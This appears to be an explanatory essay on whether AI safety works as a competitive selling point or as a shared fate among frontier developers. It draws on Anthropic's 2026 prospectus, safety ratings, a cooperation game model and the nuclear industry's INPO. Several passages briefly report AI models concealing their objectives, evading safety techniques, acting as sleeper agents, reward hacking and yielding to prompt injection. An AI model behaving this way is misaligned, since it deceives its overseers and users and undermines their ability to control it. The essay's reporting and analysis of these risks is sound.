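# Safety as a selling point and shared fate among AI developers

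## The two incentives and why they conflict

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell to many of the same buyers, so an accident at one could help or hurt the others. Customers might leave the company that failed for a more careful rival, or buyers, investors and governments might turn against the whole industry, including the careful companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its exposure to both possibilities in the prospectus for its public share offering (Form S-1), filed on 26 October 2026.

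### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-branded developer, one that presents greater care about safety as a reason to choose it. On the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company explains that it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh the public good alongside its shareholders' profits. Anthropic describes that choice as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Its reputation for safety has commercial value, which it could lose. According to the paraphrase in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand, business and financial results. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic courts business customers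 by stressing safety, so a damaged brand would presumably mean fewer of those customers.

The other warning is about accidents Anthropic didn't cause. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, the company wrote that a serious accident with another developer's model could cause "broad reputational damage" across the industry, and with it a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too, even if Claude had done nothing wrong. According to NDTV Profit, it also told investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt safety measures like its own.

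Safety as a selling point and shared fate both give Anthropic a reason to avoid accidents of its own, but they conflict over its rivals' safety. If safety wins customers, a rival's accident is a sales opportunity, and Anthropic does best when its safety record is visibly much better than its rivals'. If an accident anywhere hurts every developer, Anthropic does best when its rivals are as careful as it is, and it has a reason to help them get there even though that would erase its advantage. The same goes for OpenAI or Google. A developer that believes safety wins customers should publicise a competitor's failure, while one that believes in shared fate should worry that the publicity will hurt it too.

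### How much a risk factor proves

Both warnings come from the "Risk Factors" section of the prospectus, where a company must disclose risks that could reduce the value of its shares before it sells them to the public. Lawyers write these entries largely to limit the company's liability. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important fact, so omitting a risk that comes true may cost the company a great deal, while naming one that never does costs it almost nothing.

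This leads to long lists of risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires a notice on the cover of the prospectus stating that it has not judged whether the document is accurate.

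The S-1 is also a poor guide to which of the two incentives is stronger, because its list of risks covers only ways to lose money. The list includes the industry-wide danger but leaves out anything Anthropic might gain from an accident at OpenAI, however large.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) describes an S-1 as part box-checking and part sales pitch, and for a company that markets itself on safety, a grave warning can serve as both. This could lead Anthropic to play up the danger in its S-1, since the danger is what makes its care valuable. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business. He thinks most S-1 text is repetitive boilerplate, but that the important parts still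 deserve attention.

The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI and went public in June 2026. So custom alone did not determine how much Anthropic wrote. The difference might reflect conviction, but it might also reflect nervous lawyers or good marketing. The two warnings are best read as a clear description of two possibilities by a company with a financial stake in both. Evidence on which matters more has to come from elsewhere.

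### The terms

The competition effect is what a company gains when customers leave a rival that has had an accident. If a garage botches a brake repair and people hear about it, the garage across the road gets more customers.

The contagion effect is what a company loses when a rival's accident lowers trust in the whole industry or raises the industry's costs. When one farm's spinach makes people ill, shoppers who cannot tell which farm a bag came from stop buying spinach, so careful growers lose sales too.

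An accident can cause both effects at once, among different people, so a company cares about the net effect, which is the competition effect minus the contagion effect. Suppose a town has two taxi firms and one has a bad crash. The other gains 30 bookings a week from its rival's frightened customers and loses 10 from its own passengers who switch to the bus, for a net gain of 20. If it had gained 10 and lost 30, it would have lost 20 overall.

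Shared fate is the condition in which the contagion effect dominates, so each company loses when any other has an accident. Ferry operators on the same crossing share a fate if the port authority responds to one sinking by stopping every sailing, including those of operators with spotless maintenance records.

### The companies

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, before they started the company in 2021. They say they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*; OpenAI declined to comment on their account. They also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as doing theoretical work, which put them in competition with their former employer. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and had only about 40 people by April 2022,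 according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

*Anthropic v. OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026), citing four unnamed people, reports that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If the four people are right, Anthropic, whose founders wanted more caution, unintentionally helped speed up its rival's release.

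OpenAI now sells mainly to individuals, through subscriptions and advertisements on free versions of ChatGPT, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses that buy AI for their own work or products. These businesses mostly pay according to how much they use the models. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026) puts this pay-as-you-go income at $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from firms that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

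The two markets are only partly separate. Anthropic told investors that people who use Claude on their own then push for it at work, so an accident that frightened households could also hurt its corporate sales. Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers compete with both companies. In the Los Angeles Times, one investment analyst blamed Chinese models for weakening Anthropic's pricing power.

Unlike the two garages, these companies also have financial ties to one another. SpaceX owns a competitor of Anthropic, is one of Anthropic's largest customers, and has agreed to supply it with computing capacity worth up to $120.5 billion. Google sells models that compete with Claude and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. It also held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of the share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,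 but has pared gains since* (2026). A rival's accident could therefore hurt Anthropic by causing a customer to cut its spending or by harming a supplier, even if no buyer thought any worse of Claude.

A general loss of trust would hurt Anthropic quickly, because its income rises and falls with use while many of its costs do not. By the time its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

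### Safety frameworks

Outsiders see mainly what a developer publishes about its safety work. The central document is usually its safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might commit the company to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon and, if it can, to hold the model back until certain protections are in place. The developer writes this policy and can change it.

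Anthropic has done so more than once. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay, the October 2024 revision replaced some quantitative limits with qualitative ones, and the February 2026 revision replaced the commitment to pause development with goals that Anthropic itself calls nonbinding. After the share offering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise that sounds much firmer. In a message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that the company would pace its training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

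It is hard to know how far to trust that promise, because it sets no threshold that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. However, Amodei and his co-founders have unusual freedom to keep their word. A company they control holds 50.1% of the shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic still faces commercial pressure from its customers and its bills, but investors can apply less pressure than they could at most listed companies.

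### Three views, and what divides them

The optimistic view is that safety wins customers, which forces competitors to match the safest developer in a race to the top. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises remarks in which Amodei argued that safety wins customers because businesses want models they can understand and control. Others hold that one accident harms every developer, because buyers and governments will blame the technology, so each company has a selfish reason to want the others to be safe. A more pessimistic view is that neither incentive is strong enough for the gravest risks, because a company can lose no more than its own business, while the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

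The competition effect exists only if buyers notice an accident, care about it and have a better alternative. Pay-as-you-go pricing probably makes leaving easier, although a firm that has built its software around one model would have to redo some of that work. But it is not clear that safety brought in Anthropic's customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on enterprises, which a company with no particular interest in safety could also have chosen.

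It is just as uncertain how far blame would spread. Investors, at least, seem to treat news about one AI company as news about the others. On the morning of Anthropic's debut, the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares listed on that exchange, rose as much as 1.9%, which NBC attributed to relief for AI stocks. But this is one broadcaster's explanation of one morning, and the news was good. It doesn't show whether a safety failure would affect other AI companies' shareholders as readily, or whether it would also affect their customers.

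The remaining question is whether outsiders can see how safe a developer is, which affects the answers to the other two. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. For example, someone who takes vitamin pills for a year and stays well cannot tell whether the pills helped. If AI safety is like that, customers who want a safe developer can only choose one that looks safe, and after an accident they have no good way to tell careful companies from careless ones. The competition effect would then shrink and the contagion effect would grow. If safety is visible, careful developers can set themselves apart, which strengthens the competition effect and weakens the contagion effect.

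*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision of its framework and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation still rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, which is reason enough for investors to pay more whatever they thought of its safety framework, so the rise doesn't show that they were indifferent to the grade.

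## The case that safety wins customers

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, summarized the optimistic view at a WIRED event in December 2025, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Car buyers don't ask for less safety either, but many still choose a cheaper, less safe car. The argument therefore depends on buyers being willing to give something up for safety, such as money or the newest features, and its supporters think large companies are.

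### Why a business might pay

In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile (Kahn, 2025), Dario Amodei says that Anthropic started with no idea how it would make money. It then found what he calls "synergies" between its safety research and the models that companies wanted to buy. Anthropic's researchers study how to make models follow human instructions and how to work out why they give particular answers. The researchers worry about models much more powerful than today's, but a bank that uses AI for loan paperwork wants both things now. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, summed up the customer's question as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

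Some customers seem to reason this way. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers pushed it closer to Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. This was especially true of customers in finance and health care, where a mistake can bring a fine or a lawsuit. Salesforce is a partner of Anthropic's, so Johnston isn't a neutral witness, but he was describing other people's preferences and had little reason to invent them.

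Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025), which compares AI with software for backing up company data. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline of its kind in the United States and pay a $4.4 million ransom. Rubrik, a backup software company that Lightspeed also invested in, had already built protection against such attacks into its product. Lightspeed claims that Rubrik's customers could restore their operations in minutes while others faced weeks of disruption, and that competitors who had treated security as optional never caught up. It expects AI buyers to choose developers in the same way, with capabilities getting a developer considered and reliability winning the contract.

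The comparison supports a narrower claim than Lightspeed makes. Rubrik's customers were protecting their own data against a loss they would largely bear themselves, and they could measure how quickly they recovered. Lightspeed also credits trust for the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but doesn't show that customers chose it for trust rather than because it wrote better code. Kahn accepts that safety is a persuasive selling point but thinks Claude wins business customers largely because it performs better at the tasks they care about.

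### Four things that developers sell as safety

Kahn writes that many customers find it harder to push Claude into giving bioweapon instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. Hate speech from a shop's chatbot embarrasses the shop, a leaked secret hurts the company that owned it, and a biological weapon could kill people with no connection to either business. Developers use the word "safety" for at least four things, and a buyer has a different reason to pay for each.

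Product safety means that the customer's own product resists misuse and error. An airline's chatbot might invent a refund policy, or an email-sorting model might obey an instruction an attacker hid in a message (prompt injection). These failures hurt the buyer, so the buyer and the people who use its product get most of the benefit of preventing them. Ordinary competition should therefore reward a developer for product safety much as it rewards a manufacturer for making reliable vans.

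Data protection covers who can read the material customers send to a developer, how long the developer keeps it, and whether the developer trains new models on it. It benefits the buyer and anyone whose records the buyer holds. It can also interfere with other kinds of safety. Kahn reports that an Anthropic team that investigates users with suspicious prompts caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into infrastructure networks in Vietnam. Such a team has to see some of what users type, but a law firm with confidential files may prefer a developer that keeps nothing. Mowshowitz lists data-retention problems with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models, among the reasons the company struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026.

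Company conduct covers what a developer agrees or refuses to do as a business, such as carrying advertising or selling to armies. Some of these promises benefit customers, such as keeping advertisements out of a chatbot. Limits on military use mostly protect people who aren't customers, and they can lose the developer a buyer, as when Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the two sides were still in court in October 2026.

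Precautions against catastrophe aim to prevent harm on the scale of a pandemic or to stop a model from escaping human control. For example, Anthropic screens some papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's initial training data. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These precautions benefit everyone equally, whether or not they are the developer's customers.

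Suppose a precaution costs each of a developer's 10,000 business customers $1,000 a year and prevents an average of $1 billion a year in harm worldwide. Spread over eight billion people, the benefit is 12.5 cents each, so a company with 1,000 employees pays $1,000 for about $125 of protection. The precaution is worth a hundred times what it costs, but a customer of that size has no commercial reason to pay for it.

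The optimistic view is most plausible if customers who buy product safety also pay for some protection against catastrophe without meaning to. Anthropic runs separate models, called constitutional classifiers, to screen prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and to check Claude's answers. A defence against jailbreaks can keep a retailer's chatbot from insulting shoppers and also stop someone who wants help with a pathogen. But other precautions against catastrophe, such as postponing a training run, do nothing a retailer needs.

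### How a developer makes the claim believable

A buyer can learn something about product safety by testing a chatbot on its own questions for a month. It can learn very little that way about the other three kinds of safety, so it has to rely on reports, certificates, ratings, contracts and how the developer is set up.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model, a report on how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. These reports give outsiders far more detail than an advertisement, but the developer chooses the tests and runs many of them itself. The reports may also become less informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions "may decline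 as a result".

Certificates suit data protection best because an independent auditor can check whether a company follows a written standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security, by inspecting its access controls and deletion schedules. But confirming that a company keeps good records does not show that its model will behave well when someone tries to trick it.

Contract terms are stronger evidence, because the developer pays if it is wrong. In October 2023, Google Cloud promised to take responsibility if its business customers faced copyright claims over what its AI models generated, and it marketed the promise as "shared fate". Google meant that a supplier should share its customers' risks, not that competitors suffer for one another's accidents. OpenAI announced a similar promise the next month under the name Copyright Shield. Both companies were using these promises to sell trust,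 but neither promise concerned catastrophic risks.

A contract works for harms that a customer can prove and a developer can afford to pay for. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so a developer's promise to compensate the victims of one would be worth little.

A company's structure can affect whether it keeps its promises when they become expensive. Anthropic told investors that it intends the trust that elects most of its directors to be independent, with trustees who have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and it looks to him like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Being a public benefit corporation doesn't set Anthropic apart from its main rival, OpenAI, which adopted the same legal form in 2025.

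A founder's sacrifices may be better evidence of sincerity than a company's legal form. In the essay *Two Anthropics*, the commentator Dubach (2026) writes that OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger when it briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Amodei declined both, and Dubach thinks no other signal of sincerity would have required a greater sacrifice. The refusal does count in Amodei's favour, but he was already running a company he had founded, and the offer came from a board in crisis.

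### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the broadest rating of the companies themselves. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and governance experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' survey answers. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

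Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The same three companies led the previous edition in December 2025 with grades of C+ or C, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI has since fallen from fourth place to seventh.

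Anthropic can fairly say that independent reviewers put it ahead of its rivals. It led five of the six areas, and OpenAI led risk assessment. But the reviewers graded against an absolute standard, and no company scored above a C- for existential safety, the area closest to precautions against catastrophe. They also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence work.

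eWeek warns that these scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production, because they combine technical tests with governance and transparency. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes would learn more from tests of the models. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes. In its prompt-injection tests, attackers got past Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind and one of Nvidia's open models failing 94.3% of the time. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two best models in 4.1%.

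The developer best known for safety led neither of these tests, although it came near the top of both. Results also varied a good deal within Google, whose cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also develops safety tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's open models did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The tracker suggests that outsiders can observe some aspects of product safety, which makes it less of a credence good than precautions against catastrophe. The tracker also gives buyers a reason to compare particular models instead of company reputations.

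### Two pieces of marketing

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* is a sales sheet for businesses from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. In it, Anthropic promises customers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines".

Much of the sheet describes research that Anthropic did with far more serious dangers in mind. Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden harmful behaviour, and models that cheat on their performance measures or hide their abilities. In the sheet, Anthropic presents each as a business risk. For example, a sleeper agent could cause a data breach, and a model that cheats could hide poor results from managers. Some of this is reasonable, since companies don't want software that deceives them.

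The evidence from three customers is narrower because it concerns only product safety or data protection. A manager at GitLab, a platform for software developers, praises Claude for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour when it writes code. DoorDash, the delivery company, built a customer-service system on Claude in eight weeks, and Anthropic says Claude's ability to limit invented answers, prompt injection and abusive language helped halve the development time. An executive at nCino, which makes software for banks, says his company asked potential suppliers early on about their trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed ahead.

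nCino's account is the most useful for the optimistic view, because it describes a buyer who asked about safety early in the process. Anthropic's marketers chose it, of course, and the same executive goes on to praise the model's performance. Nor does the sheet give any figures for public-relations crises, name a certificate or offer compensation if the promise fails. It does tell buyers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remains at "AI Safety Level 2", meaning that it needs no stronger protections than Anthropic already has in place. That is a statement about catastrophic dangers, and it won't help a retailer judge whether Claude will misquote a delivery date.

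Anthropic's 2026 Super Bowl ads promoted the company's conduct to a much larger audience. The Indian Express describes one in which a young man struggling with pull-ups asks a muscular stranger how to get a six-pack. The stranger answers like a chatbot, then starts selling insoles. In another, a therapist who stands in for a chatbot advises a man on talking to his mother, then promotes products to him. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", a dig at OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

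Altman replied on X that the advertisements were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had promised not to run advertising in the way they showed. He also defended free access to ChatGPT for people who can't pay for a subscription. He had a point about the jokes, which depend on a chatbot that slips sales pitches into its advice. But his reply doesn't address Dario Amodei's broader objection, made earlier to Kahn, that a company that depends on advertising has an incentive to make its product addictive, wherever on the screen the advertisements appear.

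Anthropic had a reason to address football fans because it counts on individual users to bring Claude into their workplaces. The promise to keep advertisements out of Claude also cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, which has far more free users to support. Its main advantage is that anyone can check it by opening Claude and looking for advertisements. But viewers can't tell from it whether Claude protects their data or would help someone make a weapon.

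### The race to the top

So far the argument explains why one developer might sell safety, but not why its rivals would become safer too. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argues that the way Anthropic competes in the market can start a race to the top. He has also said that "You can't really fight the market head-on", in a magazine profile shared on Readwise, so his plan is to use competition instead of resisting it. Dubach sets out most of the reasoning, which runs as follows:

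1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful developers take part.
2. A careful developer therefore has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise less careful companies will set the standards there.
3. Its success shows that safety practices are compatible with good products, and it attracts customers, safety researchers and the attention of lawmakers.
4. Rivals copy the practices so that they don't fall behind.
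5. The practices no longer set the careful developer apart, so it has to introduce better ones.

Supporters' main example is the safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Dubach notes that the three documents have a similar structure, but he offers the alternative explanation that the companies developed them in parallel under similar pressure from regulators. The dates also allow for this, because governments were asking for such policies then. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments to publish them.

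The AI Safety Index gives some support to the rival explanation, that companies write safety frameworks to meet legal requirements. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI is the clearest example, because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. If xAI had copied Anthropic to win over careful customers, it would presumably have built one. Its framework is easier to explain as mainly a response to the law. On the other hand, OpenAI's lead in risk assessment, which the reviewers attributed to broader tests and more varied outside testing, is roughly what competition on safety should produce.

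Companies can also match one another in weakening their safety commitments. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A developer that will be careful only if its rivals are careful has no safety advantage to sell and no safer practice for them to copy.

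Dubach suggests measuring the race by comparing how quickly safety practices and new capabilities spread. In May 2026 he judged that capabilities were spreading faster. He also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue. That seems right only if customers choose Anthropic for reasons other than safety. If they chose it for its safety, its growth would give rivals more reason to copy it.

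A more recent practice is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer and examines its models and safety measures. Anthropic had voluntarily committed to accepting such evaluators, and by 19 November Mowshowitz's *AI #195* was describing OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI moved before that deadline, which supports the idea of a race on safety. But the same article says the Trump administration was already, in effect, requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so OpenAI had reason to respond to the government as well as to Anthropic.

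## The case that one developer's accident harms them all

The race to the top works only if customers can tell which developer is careful. The shared-fate view starts from the possibility that they can't. For example, a hospital that reads about another hospital's chatbot giving patients dangerous dosing advice may stop using its own chatbot, even though a different developer made it. The harm could also reach that developer through insurers, investors, governments and suppliers.

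### How the harm spreads

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of accidents in the American chemical industry, explains why innocent companies get blamed for another company's accident. Companies in one industry make similar products by similar methods, so people can learn something about one company from news about another. This applies well to AI developers, who train the same general kind of neural network on overlapping text. If one company's model turned out to have deceived its testers, other companies' customers would have good reason to worry. But the inference can go too far, since Gray Swan's tests found that some models are far easier to trick than others.

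People also react more strongly to accidents in technologies they don't understand. Barnett and King cite the psychologists Slovic and Weber, who observed that a train crash can kill many people without disturbing society much, because people know how trains go wrong. A small incident at a nuclear waste site can have far larger consequences if people take it as a sign of disasters to come. AI is more like nuclear waste than trains in this respect, especially since its own developers have predicted disasters.

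Insurers can treat a whole industry as dangerous after one company's accident. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King quote a 1985 report that insurers had become reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no hazard to the public. Similarly, if insurers stopped covering chatbot mistakes after an AI accident, a bank might have to drop Claude even if it trusted Anthropic.

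Investors may react similarly, and studies have found that competitors' shares fell after drug recalls, car recalls and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Such a reaction would quickly affect frontier developers because they depend heavily on outside money. Raising the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point adds $1 billion a year to a company's costs.

Governments often regulate a whole industry after one company's failure, either because a single rule is easier to administer or because they can't tell who was at fault. When the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. Barnett and King also note that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant between the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and their 2008 article. New rules might cost a careful developer less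 than a careless one, because the careful developer already follows some of them, but a freeze on new models would hurt both.

The cause of one company's accident can also be present at other companies. Oil companies hire contractors to do much of the work of drilling wells. Halliburton cemented a well in the Timor Sea that blew out in August 2009. It also cemented BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, where a blowout the following April killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found, in a chapter of its report called *Changing Business as Usual*, that the Macondo cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's laboratory tests. The Australian inquiry into the earlier blowout declined to criticise Halliburton because the well's operator was in charge of the cementing. AI developers rely on a small number of chip makers and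 cloud providers, use much of the same open-source software, and borrow one another's published methods. A security hole in software they all used would be a fault in every company's product, so customers would be right to blame them all.

An accident could also be large enough to hurt the other developers directly, regardless of their reputations for safety. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, the disease would infect the staff and customers of every developer.

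### A collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why companies might all cut corners on safety even though each would prefer that none did. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

The argument assumes that the first company to release a new kind of AI system gains at least a moderate advantage. Testing a system thoroughly takes time, so a company that cuts its testing can release sooner, which gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they release in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

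Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't generally race to sell untested pills. Askell and colleagues think this is most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how risky a complex model is, harm often falls on people who aren't customers, and there was little regulation aimed at AI. Governments have since passed more AI laws, but the other two reasons still apply.

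They simplify the problem to a game between two companies, each of which can develop responsibly or not. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show what one company gains from each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 14 | 4 |

Cutting corners pays better here whatever the rival does, because 14 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 2. Yet both companies would rather both be careful (10 each) than both cut corners (4 each). If p is the probability the developer gives to its rival being careful, then being careful is the better choice when

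p × 10 + (1 − p) × 2 > p × 14 + (1 − p) × 4

which is never true with these numbers. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

1. High trust: the developer is more confident that its rival will be careful, so p is higher.
2. Shared upside: both gain more when both are careful, so the 10 is higher.
3. Low exposure: a careful developer loses less when its rival cuts corners, so the 2 is higher.
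4. Low advantage: a developer gains less by cutting corners while its rival is careful, so the 14 is lower.
5. Shared downside: both do worse when both cut corners, so the 4 is lower.

Suppose customers leave careless developers, so the 14 falls to 8. Being careful is now the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If it then learns that two careless companies would do each other more damage than it had assumed, so the 4 falls to 3, being careful is the better choice even when the chance of a careful rival is only a bit more than one in three. Because customers who reward safety lower the 14, safety as a selling point can make cooperation easier, even though it also gives each developer a reason to welcome its rival's failures.

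Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is too simple. Companies can be careful to different degrees, may cut corners without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its word. But real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to retaliate.

They argue that close competition makes the problem worse, because a company only slightly behind gains more by cutting corners. They recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, working together on safety research, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding or punishing companies according to their standards. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic,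 now OpenAI's close rival, didn't exist when they wrote.

### Hostages of each other

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem in March 1979, when the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident showed the other operators that the public would judge them by the worst plant in the country. The founding chairman of the industry's new inspection body said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the industry responded.

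In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Deepwater Horizon commission studied it as a possible model for oil companies. By 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from operators for at least 18 months, and the rest were employees of other operators who joined for that inspection only. Each team prepared for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site.

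INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. At a conference each year, its president privately reads out every site's grade to the chief executives of all the operators, and any executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges lower premiums for better plants. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover.

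The operators had another reason to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, the owners of every other American reactor have to contribute. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made them "the effective insurers of each other" and that Three Mile Island made them realise it.

INPO's authority was uncertain until the case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems, including workers asleep on the job, and found the company's response inadequate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their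 jobs in 1988.

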